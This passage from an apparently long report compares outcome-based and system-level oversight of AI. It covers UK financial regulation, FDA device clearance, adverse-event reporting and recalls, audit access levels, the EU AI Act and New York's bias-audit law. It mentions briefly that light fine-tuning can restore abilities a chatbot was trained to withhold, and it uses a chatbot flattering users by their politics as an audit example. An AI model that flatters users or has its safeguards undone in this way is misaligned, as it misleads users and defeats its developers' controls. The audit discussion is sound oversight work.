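Using AI for supervision would make outcome oversight faster and broader, but the FCA would still be looking mainly at outcomes. It would also depend on firms recording the right information in a consistent form, because neither an AI nor a human supervisor can explain a difference in rates if the lender did not record the reason.

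Firms increasingly use AI to produce the evidence about outcomes, which complicates supervision. Insurance Business reports that Reassured, an insurance broker, now has AI audit all of its two million monthly calls, where it previously audited 12% of them. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025) reports that NatWest has tested agentic AI that investigates and analyses complaints. Checking every call is a big improvement, but if the auditing AI consistently fails to recognise a confused customer, the firm's figures will look better than its service, and a supervisor who reads only the figures will not know. Somebody therefore has to test the AI that measures outcomes, even if the regulator otherwise judges firms only by results.

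Mills seems to accept part of this point. The review also recommends that the FCA build its own capability to assess AI models and systems, because it may need to understand their behaviour without relying solely on what firms and providers tell it. The review adds that this should not become a certification function, so the FCA would study models to supervise better, but firms would not need its approval before using one.

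### The guidance of October and November

The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026. It gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes. It concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep important services running. It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O’Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*.

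On the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). LawFuel reports that she confirmed the FCA was building the Mills recommendations into its current work and becoming an "agentic regulator" itself. The Latham & Watkins lawyers told firms to expect closer scrutiny, to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected supervisory and enforcement action over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms.

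If the FCA can identify failings across 200 firms, it has a sector-wide view that Ofsted lacks. The guidance also addresses much of the Treasury Committee's complaint, and came out before the committee's deadline. But it does so through examples, so a lender whose model resembles none of them still has to work out the answer for itself.

On 19 November the FCA published details of a platform that collects real-world examples of AI adoption in finance, intended to help firms spot trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). Five days later it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects from firms that develop or deploy AI agents. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently with customers.

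The statement is also addressed to technology providers and social media platforms, many of which are not authorised firms and so do not owe customers the Consumer Duty. The FCA was telling these companies what it expects of them even though its usual duties may not bind them. This is sensible early on, but much weaker than supervising them.

### Do outcome duties turn into something softer?

Reed and colleagues objected in July 2026 that leniency towards firms which follow guidance weakens a duty to achieve outcomes, and each new piece of guidance strengthens that objection. In principle, a lender that overcharges has broken the rule even if nobody could have predicted what its AI would do. But if the lender followed the guidance, it may only have to correct its future conduct, which gives it a strong reason to concentrate on the guidance.

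Governance requirements have a similar effect. Regulators expect firms to set up systems that identify and reduce risks, monitor what happens and make corrections. No such system can prevent every failure, so a regulator that required the system will find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but short of an absolute duty.

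Financial Institutions News reported that, when four UK regulators set out their thinking on AI agents, the FCA said firms using agentic AI, or any other tool, must comply with the Consumer Duty and deliver good outcomes. Reed and colleagues think the FCA would be unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as a defence, although they note that the Mills Review left the question to future reform of liability law.

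Reed and colleagues are probably right about the direction, but they read the Consumer Duty as stricter than it is. The Duty requires firms to *act to deliver* good outcomes, and its standard is what a prudent firm could reasonably be expected to do. It never guaranteed that every customer would be treated well. Some of the softness that Reed and colleagues attribute to guidance was in the Duty from the beginning.

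The point about isolated failures is also weaker for an AI than for an employee. A loan officer may misjudge a single application, but a faulty pricing model repeats its error for every customer of the same kind, and a regulator would readily treat 2,000 overpriced loans as serious. The point fits agentic AI better, because an agent may do something strange once and never do it again.

A more worrying point in the same paper is that careful monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while thin monitoring lets it plead ignorance. The Consumer Duty partly prevents this, since a firm that doesn't monitor at all is in breach. But the lender still chooses most of its comparisons. If it never compares rates by age within each risk group, its annual report to the board will look better than a more diligent competitor's, and a supervisor has to know enough to ask about the missing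 comparison.

Some in industry have the opposite fear about guidance. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission to Mills on behalf of banks, insurers and investment firms, asked for more clarity about the Duty and senior managers' responsibilities, though some members worried that guidance would become rules in practice. Both fears could come true if firms feel bound to copy every example of good practice and then feel safe once they have. The effect of the October paper will become clear when the FCA deals with a lender that followed the paper's examples closely but still overcharged customers. If the lender has to compensate them in full, the Duty still holds firms responsible for outcomes, even if there is no fine.

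### Where finance does examine the systems

Financial regulators do not rely on outcomes alone. In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, the regulator works with firms that are ready to put an AI application on the market while they test it, before it affects customers. An earlier stage, the sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting. Applications for the first Live Testing group closed in September 2025, and work with those firms was due to begin that October. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation report after about twelve months.

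The programme lets the FCA learn how firms test models, and the October guidance drew on it. But it is a very limited safeguard, because ten or twenty volunteers are a tiny share of the tens of thousands of firms the FCA regulates, and a lender with something to hide is unlikely to apply. Taking part also does not mean the FCA has approved the product.

Banks face a stricter regime from a different regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A survey of AI guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard includes the PRA's statement on model risk, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and it covers their other models too, including ones they buy.

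Such a bank must keep an inventory of its models, rank them by how much damage they could do, and document how each was built and what its limits are. People who did not develop the model must then validate it by checking the data and assumptions, testing the results and deciding whether the model is fit for its purpose. The bank then monitors the model and restricts or replaces it if its performance declines. This is a system audit with fairly deep access, at least for models the bank built itself. The bank's own staff usually carry it out, and the PRA supervises how well they do so.

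In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set the precedent in 2011 with joint guidance, often called SR 11-7, that told banks to subject their models to independent challenge. They have since become less strict with smaller institutions. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate models every year.

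These model rules grew out of concern for the bank's safety. If the imaginary lender were a large bank, its validators would ask whether the loan model predicts defaults accurately and whether the bank could lose money by trusting it. The model that adds two points for people who don't shop around might pass easily, because it predicts well and is very profitable. Validators would catch the problem only if fair treatment were on the list of things to test.

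Mills recommends moving in that direction, with the FCA and PRA supporting better ways to manage the risks that models pose to customers. The review also notes that validating a model once doesn't always work well for general-purpose AI, which can be opaque, drift and behave in ways nobody planned. It recommends that testing continue while the system is in use. A bank that did this for its loan model would examine the system and the outcomes together, and could trace a gap in the rates to the part of the model that produced it.

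## Why are medical devices examined before use as well as watched afterwards?

Medical device regulators want evidence about a product before anyone relies on it, because the harm from a failure may be irreversible. If software overlooks a collapsed lung and the patient dies, the hospital can't put that right the way a lender can refund customers it overcharged. Regulators also want reports once the product is in use, because testing before sale involves only some of the patients, staff and equipment it will be used with. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes records from both stages, so researchers have been able to check how well each stage works for AI.

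### What a manufacturer shows before sale

Suppose a company has software that scores chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung, and a hospital uses the scores to put the most urgent images at the top of the radiologist's list. In the US, the company would almost certainly apply through the 510(k) route. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of AI device clearances go through this route. The company must show that its software is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate takes the De Novo route instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes.

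The FDA tells 510(k) applicants to have ready the device's classification, predicate, labelling, specifications and performance data. The performance data may come from bench, animal or clinical testing. The X-ray company might run its software on 600 stored images that radiologists have already read, then report how many collapsed lungs the software found and how many healthy ones it flagged by mistake. FDA staff review those results but don't normally run the software themselves, so this is a system audit with outside-the-box access.

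The 510(k) route does not require the company to try the software on new patients. Tinglong Dai, who led a study of AI device recalls, told MedTech Dive, "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it." Li and colleagues used a language model to read the public summaries of 1,227 AI devices. Only about 10% described a prospective study, meaning one that collects data from new patients as they arrive, and that share hardly changed between 1995 and 2025. The share describing studies at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%. Only 27% of the summaries mentioned testing clinicians and software together. Omitting that test is serious for the X-ray tool, because a radiologist who trusts a low score may leave an urgent image until the afternoon.

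*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, argues that equivalence also passes gaps in evidence down chains of predicates. The X-ray tool may match a 2021 product that matched a 2017 one that nobody ever tried on patients. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance on when a 510(k) application may need clinical data, but MedTech Dive reported in 2025 that the agency had still not finalized it.

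Some of the missing evidence may be in files that the public can't see. The public summaries average eleven pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. The review may therefore be more thorough than it appears from the summaries, but a hospital choosing between two products has only the summaries to go on.

### Approving changes in advance

A company normally has to notify the FDA again, with supporting data, if it significantly changes a device in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software, which is often updated. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software version updates.

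The FDA can review a manufacturer's planned changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

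The X-ray company might plan to retrain its software every year on images from new machines. In its plan, it could promise to test each new version on 1,000 images kept out of the training data, and to release the version only if it found at least 90% of the collapsed lungs and did no worse on children than before. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals. The company would probably need a new application to have the software look for pneumonia too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains which changes still require one.

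This is a sensible compromise, because the FDA settles the test before anybody knows the result. But the company runs the test itself, and the plan covers only changes that the company decides to make. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from adaptive ones, which keep learning and can drift without the manufacturer deliberately changing them. Even a locked tool can get worse if a hospital buys a different X-ray machine or starts treating sicker patients. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices therefore also discusses plans for monitoring performance after sale, including ways to detect shifts in the data.

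### What happens after sale

US manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The reports go into a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which also accepts voluntary reports from patients and clinicians.

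If a product turns out to be defective or dangerous, the company can recall it, either by removing it or by correcting it. For software, the correction can be as simple as a patch. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and independent approved bodies check all but the lowest-risk products before sale. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) Regulations, which took effect on 16 June 2025, strengthened monitoring after sale. Manufacturers must plan how they will collect data on a device throughout its life, report serious incidents within 15 days and tell the MHRA about a significant rise in less serious ones. The last duty matters for AI because a faulty model may cause many small errors without a single serious one, but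 it still depends on somebody recognising each error as an incident.

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, which it opened in 2024. The programme works with a few manufacturers on real products to find out what evidence AI devices should need, and a second group joined in 2025. As with the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, the regulator learns a lot, but only about a handful of volunteers.

### What the adverse event reports contain

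American researchers have used MAUDE to test whether this reporting works for AI. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, took 823 that it had cleared from 2010 to 2023 and linked them to 943 reports over the same period. That is little more than one report per device in up to fourteen years, and the reports were very unevenly spread. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, nearly two thirds between them. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but by their own breakdown the four most-reported product types produced about 82%.)

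The number of reports in MAUDE does not show how safe a device is. A count may be high because the maker is conscientious about reporting, and MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can turn the counts into a rate. A device with few reports may still have serious faults. One platform for monitoring heart rates had only two reports, both for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people.

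The reports also lacked basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% had no date and 13% omitted the occupation. Location would be especially useful for AI, because a tool that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients.

Manufacturers classed 91% of the events as malfunctions and only two as deaths. Both death reports suggested that the device was not responsible. In another case, heart analysis software appeared to miss a problem in a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

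Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, asked more directly whether a reader could tell what part the AI had played. They reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and found that the AI was potentially involved in 108 (25%), while another 148 (35%) contained too little information to judge. A regulator using these reports to monitor AI would therefore have to set aside more than a third of them, and would still have to establish whether the AI was at fault in the 108.

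Reading the reports more closely can correct some of this. Li and colleagues had a language model reclassify 1,841 reports from their written descriptions, without showing it the manufacturers' labels. The model disagreed with the manufacturers about the type of event in 119 reports. Human reviewers who looked at a sample of these disagreements chose the model's label in 88% of the cases where they had a preference. All four reviewers agreed that one report filed as an injury should have been filed as a death. In that case, a 78-year-old stroke patient had vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and the position of the camera had kept staff from seeing her distress. But even the corrected label doesn't show whether AI played a part, because the scanner belongs to an AI-enabled product while the report describes a camera and a head coil.

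*AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, an earlier study from Macquarie University, gives some support to judging AI by its effects. Of the 266 AI safety events it analysed from MAUDE, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device, including its algorithm. Human factors were more prominent in the events that harmed patients. An auditor who examined only the algorithm would have missed most of these problems. However, the algorithm's share of the reports is probably lower than its share of the errors, because staff can see a blurred image or a missing file but may never notice a wrong score.

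### A form designed for broken hardware

The reporting system developed around products such as stents and hip implants. A broken stent involves one patient, one device and one event, and the reporting form has a field for each. The X-ray software can fail without producing an event of that kind.

Suppose diagnostic software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a collapsed lung, and the lung turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from that one case whether the software was wrong, because one in five patients with that score should not have the condition. But if it gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 have the condition, the software is clearly overestimating the risk, since about 80 should have had it. Babic and colleagues use a similar example to show that some faults exist only across a group of patients, while the FDA's MAUDE database collects reports about individuals.

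Drift, which has two main types, causes a similar difficulty. In covariate shift, the kind of patient changes. For example, a glucose tool developed on obese younger men might be used for older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the link between the patient's characteristics and the illness changes, so the same signs no longer mean the same thing. Either can make a tool gradually less accurate without it failing on any particular day, and the form has no category for a change in the patients.

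Bias is hard to report because it can't be seen in a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer tool that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for paler patients. Each false alarm looks like ordinary caution to the doctor. The pattern appears only when someone compares patients with lighter and darker skin whose moles are medically alike.

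A tool can also be useless without harming anyone directly. If doctors in an emergency department find that its scores don't help, they will probably ignore them. They are unlikely to file a report, since nothing has malfunctioned, and the manufacturer may never learn that the scores aren't being used.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every quarter on substantial changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. Manufacturers would also check performance for different groups and compare similar patients. Babic and colleagues admit that a manufacturer may not know that the patients have changed.

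Not all of these weaknesses of case reports apply to outcome figures. An inspectorate that compared error rates across hospitals, as the FCA might compare loan rates across lenders, could find some of the faults that MAUDE misses, but it would need more than a hospital's usual statistics. To check whether about 80% of patients given a score of 80% turn out to have the condition, somebody has to save the software's scores and match them with the final diagnoses. The inspectorate is then examining the system's outputs as well as what happened to patients.

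### What recalls add

Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem than reports, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of those events. About 43% of all the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended.

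Lee and colleagues also looked at testing before sale and found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Validation included tests on stored data as well as prospective trials. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

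A later study makes the link with validation look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The simple percentages look striking:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
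|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. They estimated the hazard of recall, roughly the chance that a company will recall a device at a given moment if it hasn't already done so. Missing information about a study raised the hazard by 39%, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 16% reduction to an increase of about 250%. For a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no safety signals, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, again with wide and overlapping intervals. The abstract's claim that devices with missing information had an increased likelihood of recall is firmer than these figures justify. With only 43 recalls to analyse, a precise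 estimate was unlikely.

Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of the software-only products. Some of these recalls will have had nothing to do with AI.

In an analysis they call exploratory, Li and colleagues found that devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing had a 57% lower hazard of a first adverse event report. The results of all three studies agree in direction, but the studies draw on overlapping lists of FDA devices, so they aren't independent confirmations. Companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. Testing before sale probably prevents some failures, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

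Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and found no match in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, companies presumably discovered many of these faults in other ways, such as their own tests. A regulator who relied on published reports of harm would have had no warning of faults in about half of the recalled devices.

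The recall records also contain little information about how an AI model failed. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues counted 162 recalls of AI devices and found that manufacturers attributed 42% to software design, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices as a whole. A fairer comparison is with other software-related devices, at 32%. "Software design" could describe a model that misses collapsed lungs or a screen that shows the wrong patient's name, and a regulator would want to treat those very differently.

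Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. Dai suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if there was no public clinical data, no validation after sale and no proof that the device works in practice. A time limit would let useful products reach patients early while giving companies a reason to study the effects. It would also expose patients to unproven devices until the limit expired, so five years seems too long for software that determines which patients wait.

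### Don't we accept medicines without knowing how they work?

Medicines are probably the best argument for judging AI by its effects. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) points out that scientists do not fully understand how some widely prescribed drugs work, and that some drugs turned out to work differently than first thought. Doctors prescribe them because they know what the drugs do to patients. If a regulator can approve a pill without a complete explanation of how it works, it seems odd to demand one for software that reads X-rays.

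Like Ofsted's comparison with a firewall, the comparison with drugs is a reason not to demand the code. It is a poor argument for waiting to see what happens, because drug companies have to run controlled trials before they sell a new medicine. Researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or the usual treatment, then compare the results, which they can do without knowing how the drug works. The nearest equivalent for the X-ray software would be a prospective study in which some radiologists use it and others don't, but only about one AI device summary in ten describes a prospective study of any kind. Most AI devices are therefore allowed to have an unexplained mechanism, as drugs are, without having passed the test that justifies this for drugs.

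It is easier to test the accuracy of software than to test a pill. A manufacturer can run 10,000 stored X-rays through a new version overnight without endangering anyone, so a full trial would be a wasteful way to check the accuracy of every tool that measures the width of a heart. But stored images cannot show how staff will respond to the scores. Balendran and colleagues cite a study in Thai clinics that looked at how an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease affected patients and nurses' decisions.

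Drug regulators keep collecting evidence for years after trials end, because trials rarely include more than 3,000 people, too few to reveal rare side effects, and often leave out the very old, the very young and people with several illnesses. Patients, clinicians and companies can report suspected reactions using a shared medical vocabulary, and manufacturers produce periodic safety reports. Hospitals have no equally developed system for AI, although Balendran and colleagues think hospitals could adapt much of this one.

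The other difference is that a drug does not change after approval. A tablet from 2026 contains the same active ingredient as one from 2020, so six years of reports all concern the same substance. The X-ray software may have gone through nine versions in that time. Evidence that version three was safe does not settle whether version nine is, and dividing a small number of reports among nine versions leaves very few for each. A drug's effects can also vary as doctors give it to new kinds of patients or combine it with other medicines, but its manufacturer cannot alter pills already sold the way a software manufacturer can update its product in every hospital overnight.

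Drug safety specialists sometimes investigate a suspected reaction by stopping the drug to see whether the problem goes away, and occasionally by giving it again. With software, an investigator could run the same X-ray through the same version as often as necessary, at no risk to the patient. This would show whether the software had missed the abnormality in the lung, though it would not be enough to trace an injury to the tool. The investigator would need access to the version of the system that was running on the day, which is why Balendran and colleagues want every report of an AI incident to include the version details.

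## What do audits of the system itself find, and what do they miss?

An investigator who reruns an old X-ray through a hospital's software is already doing a small black-box audit of the system. She could learn more from the software's weights or the developer's test records, but that would take more skill and time, and the developer would have to trust her with its secrets.

### Trying cases that haven't happened yet

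Outcome data covers only people whom a system has already dealt with. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor can run black-box tests before anyone uses the system, and can make up cases that haven't arisen. At the imaginary lender whose AI model sets loan rates, a tester could invent an applicant who moved to the UK last month, or one whose income halved in March, and see what rate the model offers without waiting for a real borrower to accept a bad loan.

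A tester can also change one thing about an applicant and keep the rest fixed. Suppose the model offers a loan at 12% to a man with £30,000 in wages. The tester relabels the £30,000 as pension income and runs the application again. If the offer is now 13.2%, the source of income caused the rise. The lender's outcome figures would show this less clearly, because its pensioners also differ from its workers in savings, debts and much else. Repeating the change on 1,000 applications gives an average effect and shows which applicants it affects most. Cen and Alur consider it a major strength of black-box evidence that the auditor can definitely attribute the result to the system under audit.

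The test can miss bias if the tester changes the wrong input. The lender's model uses credit files, income and bank transactions, so changing an applicant's date of birth might reveal no age bias even if borrowers over 65 do pay more. The cause could be their pensions or their very old bank accounts. The tester can change these together to create a more realistic older applicant, but the result then depends partly on the tester's assumptions about older applicants.

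These tests are fairly cheap to run, since the tester needs only a login, a spreadsheet and some knowledge of lending. The developer doesn't have to reveal its code. Cen and Alur add that one standard test can serve many models, because it doesn't depend on how any of them works. A supervisor could put the same 1,000 invented applicants through forty lenders' models and compare the offers.

Testing a system is weak on coverage, because even a tool with only twenty yes-or-no inputs accepts more than a million different records, and a chatbot accepts any text. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and that unusual failures tend to escape ordinary test sets. Testing can prove that a fault exists, but a test that finds none shows only that the model handled those particular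 inputs well.

Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If a school's chatbot refuses to discuss methods of self-harm, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter the supplier added. The auditor can't tell which, and so can't say what would happen if the supplier replaced the filter. For the same reason, a black-box audit does little to help the developer fix the problems it finds.

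### Looking inside the model

White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes for a particular input) and the gradients (how a small change in each part of the input, such as a pixel in an X-ray, would alter the output). An auditor of the X-ray software can use the gradients to search much more efficiently than a black-box tester for images that the software gets badly wrong. Casper and colleagues report that such searches are far better at finding weaknesses in systems that process images.

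An auditor can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. A black-box tester can compare its answers to the two groups. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier on the model's activations and test whether it can predict the user's politics. If the classifier can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. If it can, the result is harder to interpret, because a model may encode information without using it.

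A third technique is fine-tuning, or giving a trained model a little more training. Developers train chatbots to withhold harmful material, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that further training on a few examples can restore the suppressed ability. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can check whether the ability remains, which matters if customers will be able to adapt the model.

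These methods require specialists, and they are still unreliable for large models. Nobody can yet explain thoroughly how such a model reaches its answers. Simple models are easier to inspect. If the absence predictor at the imaginary school is a formula that adds points for each past absence, an inspector with white-box access could read it in ten minutes and see that a pupil who joined last week starts with no points. That would take less work than any statistical study of recent arrivals.

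Developers worry most about confidentiality, since anyone who can copy the weights can copy the product. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely.
- It can bring auditors into a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its inspectors (more than 300 of them) to nuclear sites.
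- Contracts and the law can bind AI auditors to secrecy and independence, as they already bind financial auditors.

The technology for the remote option is still unfinished, because an outsider might be able to reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results. Casper and colleagues also make the good point that a developer's staff may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire its employees.

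### Reading the developer's records

Auditors with outside-the-box access, for example to the training procedure, can learn why a system behaves as it does. Cen and Alur describe how one objective in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" around 2017. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the choice or drop it.

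If a supervisor read in the loan model's documentation before launch that the lender had trained it to maximise profit, they would have good reason to ask about customers who don't shop around. With outcome data alone, they would have no reason to ask until those customers had overpaid.

With records of the developer's own tests, an auditor can see what has already been checked and concentrate on the rest. Auditors can also find problems in the training data. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked.

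Records describe how the developer made a system, but Cen and Alur stress that they don't settle how it behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, because the result also depends on many later choices, including the numbers from which training starts. The records may also lack detail, since Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation as slow, optional work. An experienced supervisor can read a design document without much technical help, but checking a dataset takes a data scientist and may expose personal information. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably a developer's most valuable secret, so companies guard it closely.

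### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient and Cen and Alur call it the necessary minimum, but they disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box testing can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and intent often matters when assigning blame under American law. Casper and colleagues accept that being able to query a system is useful.

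Cen and Alur would begin with black-box access and add more when the question requires it. They think full access is often unnecessary, because an auditor covering many systems can't design a new procedure for each. Casper and colleagues instead want access to rise with the level of scrutiny, and they distrust the industry's preference for less. They quote Google's 2021 claim to the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and call it unsubstantiated.

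Casper and colleagues differ from Cen and Alur largely because they have different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with advanced general-purpose models, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test. Cen and Alur's recurring example is hiring software. Absence predictors and loan models are more like hiring software, so black-box access looks like the sensible default for an inspectorate that deals with them, with the developer's records a close second.

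Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide when to ask for more access. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "this model gives the same rate to pensioners and workers who are equally likely to default", and decides in advance how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. That threshold determines how often the auditor wrongly accuses a lender whose model is fair. If black-box results can't settle the question at that threshold, the auditor has a specific reason to request further access.

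A regulator can't use statistics to choose whether to presume that a model is fair or unfair, but the choice determines who has to prove the case. An auditor with weak evidence must let the model pass if the law presumes it is fair, whereas the lender has to produce the evidence if the law presumes it is unfair.

More access to the model doesn't help if the fault lies elsewhere. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how AI fits with other components and its surroundings. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite a survey in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures were aimed at the model and only 3% at the full system. At the hospital, an audit of the X-ray software would find nothing wrong if the software scored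 every image correctly but passed the scores to a worklist that somebody had set to show the lowest first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on the developer's records. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, automated grading, admissions and many medical devices. According to Verma and colleagues, developers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs and give users adequate information. Before going on the market, a system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. The developer then signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE mark.

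Independent organisations called notified bodies carry out the assessment in certain cases, such as for some biometric systems. For most tools that schools and employers buy, the developer does its own assessment. The Act is stricter than a voluntary standard because a false declaration breaks the law. But a school that sees the CE mark on a grading tool usually can't assume that an outsider has tested it.

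National authorities have much stronger powers than a school. Under Article 74 of the Act, they can see a high-risk system's documentation and the data the developer used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. This resembles the approach Cen and Alur recommend, since the authority starts with less intrusive evidence and must justify going further. UK inspectorates have no equivalent general power.

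According to Cen and Alur, developers must also monitor a high-risk system after sale and reassess it whenever they substantially modify it. People will disagree about what counts as substantial. Davis and colleagues note that it is still unclear when a company that builds on somebody else's general-purpose model has changed it enough to take on legal obligations of its own. Many suppliers of tutoring chatbots face this uncertainty because they build on such models.

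Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable the first assessments would be only a few months old, so there is hardly any evidence yet about their findings. An older law in New York has produced much more evidence.

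### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have the tools independently audited every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

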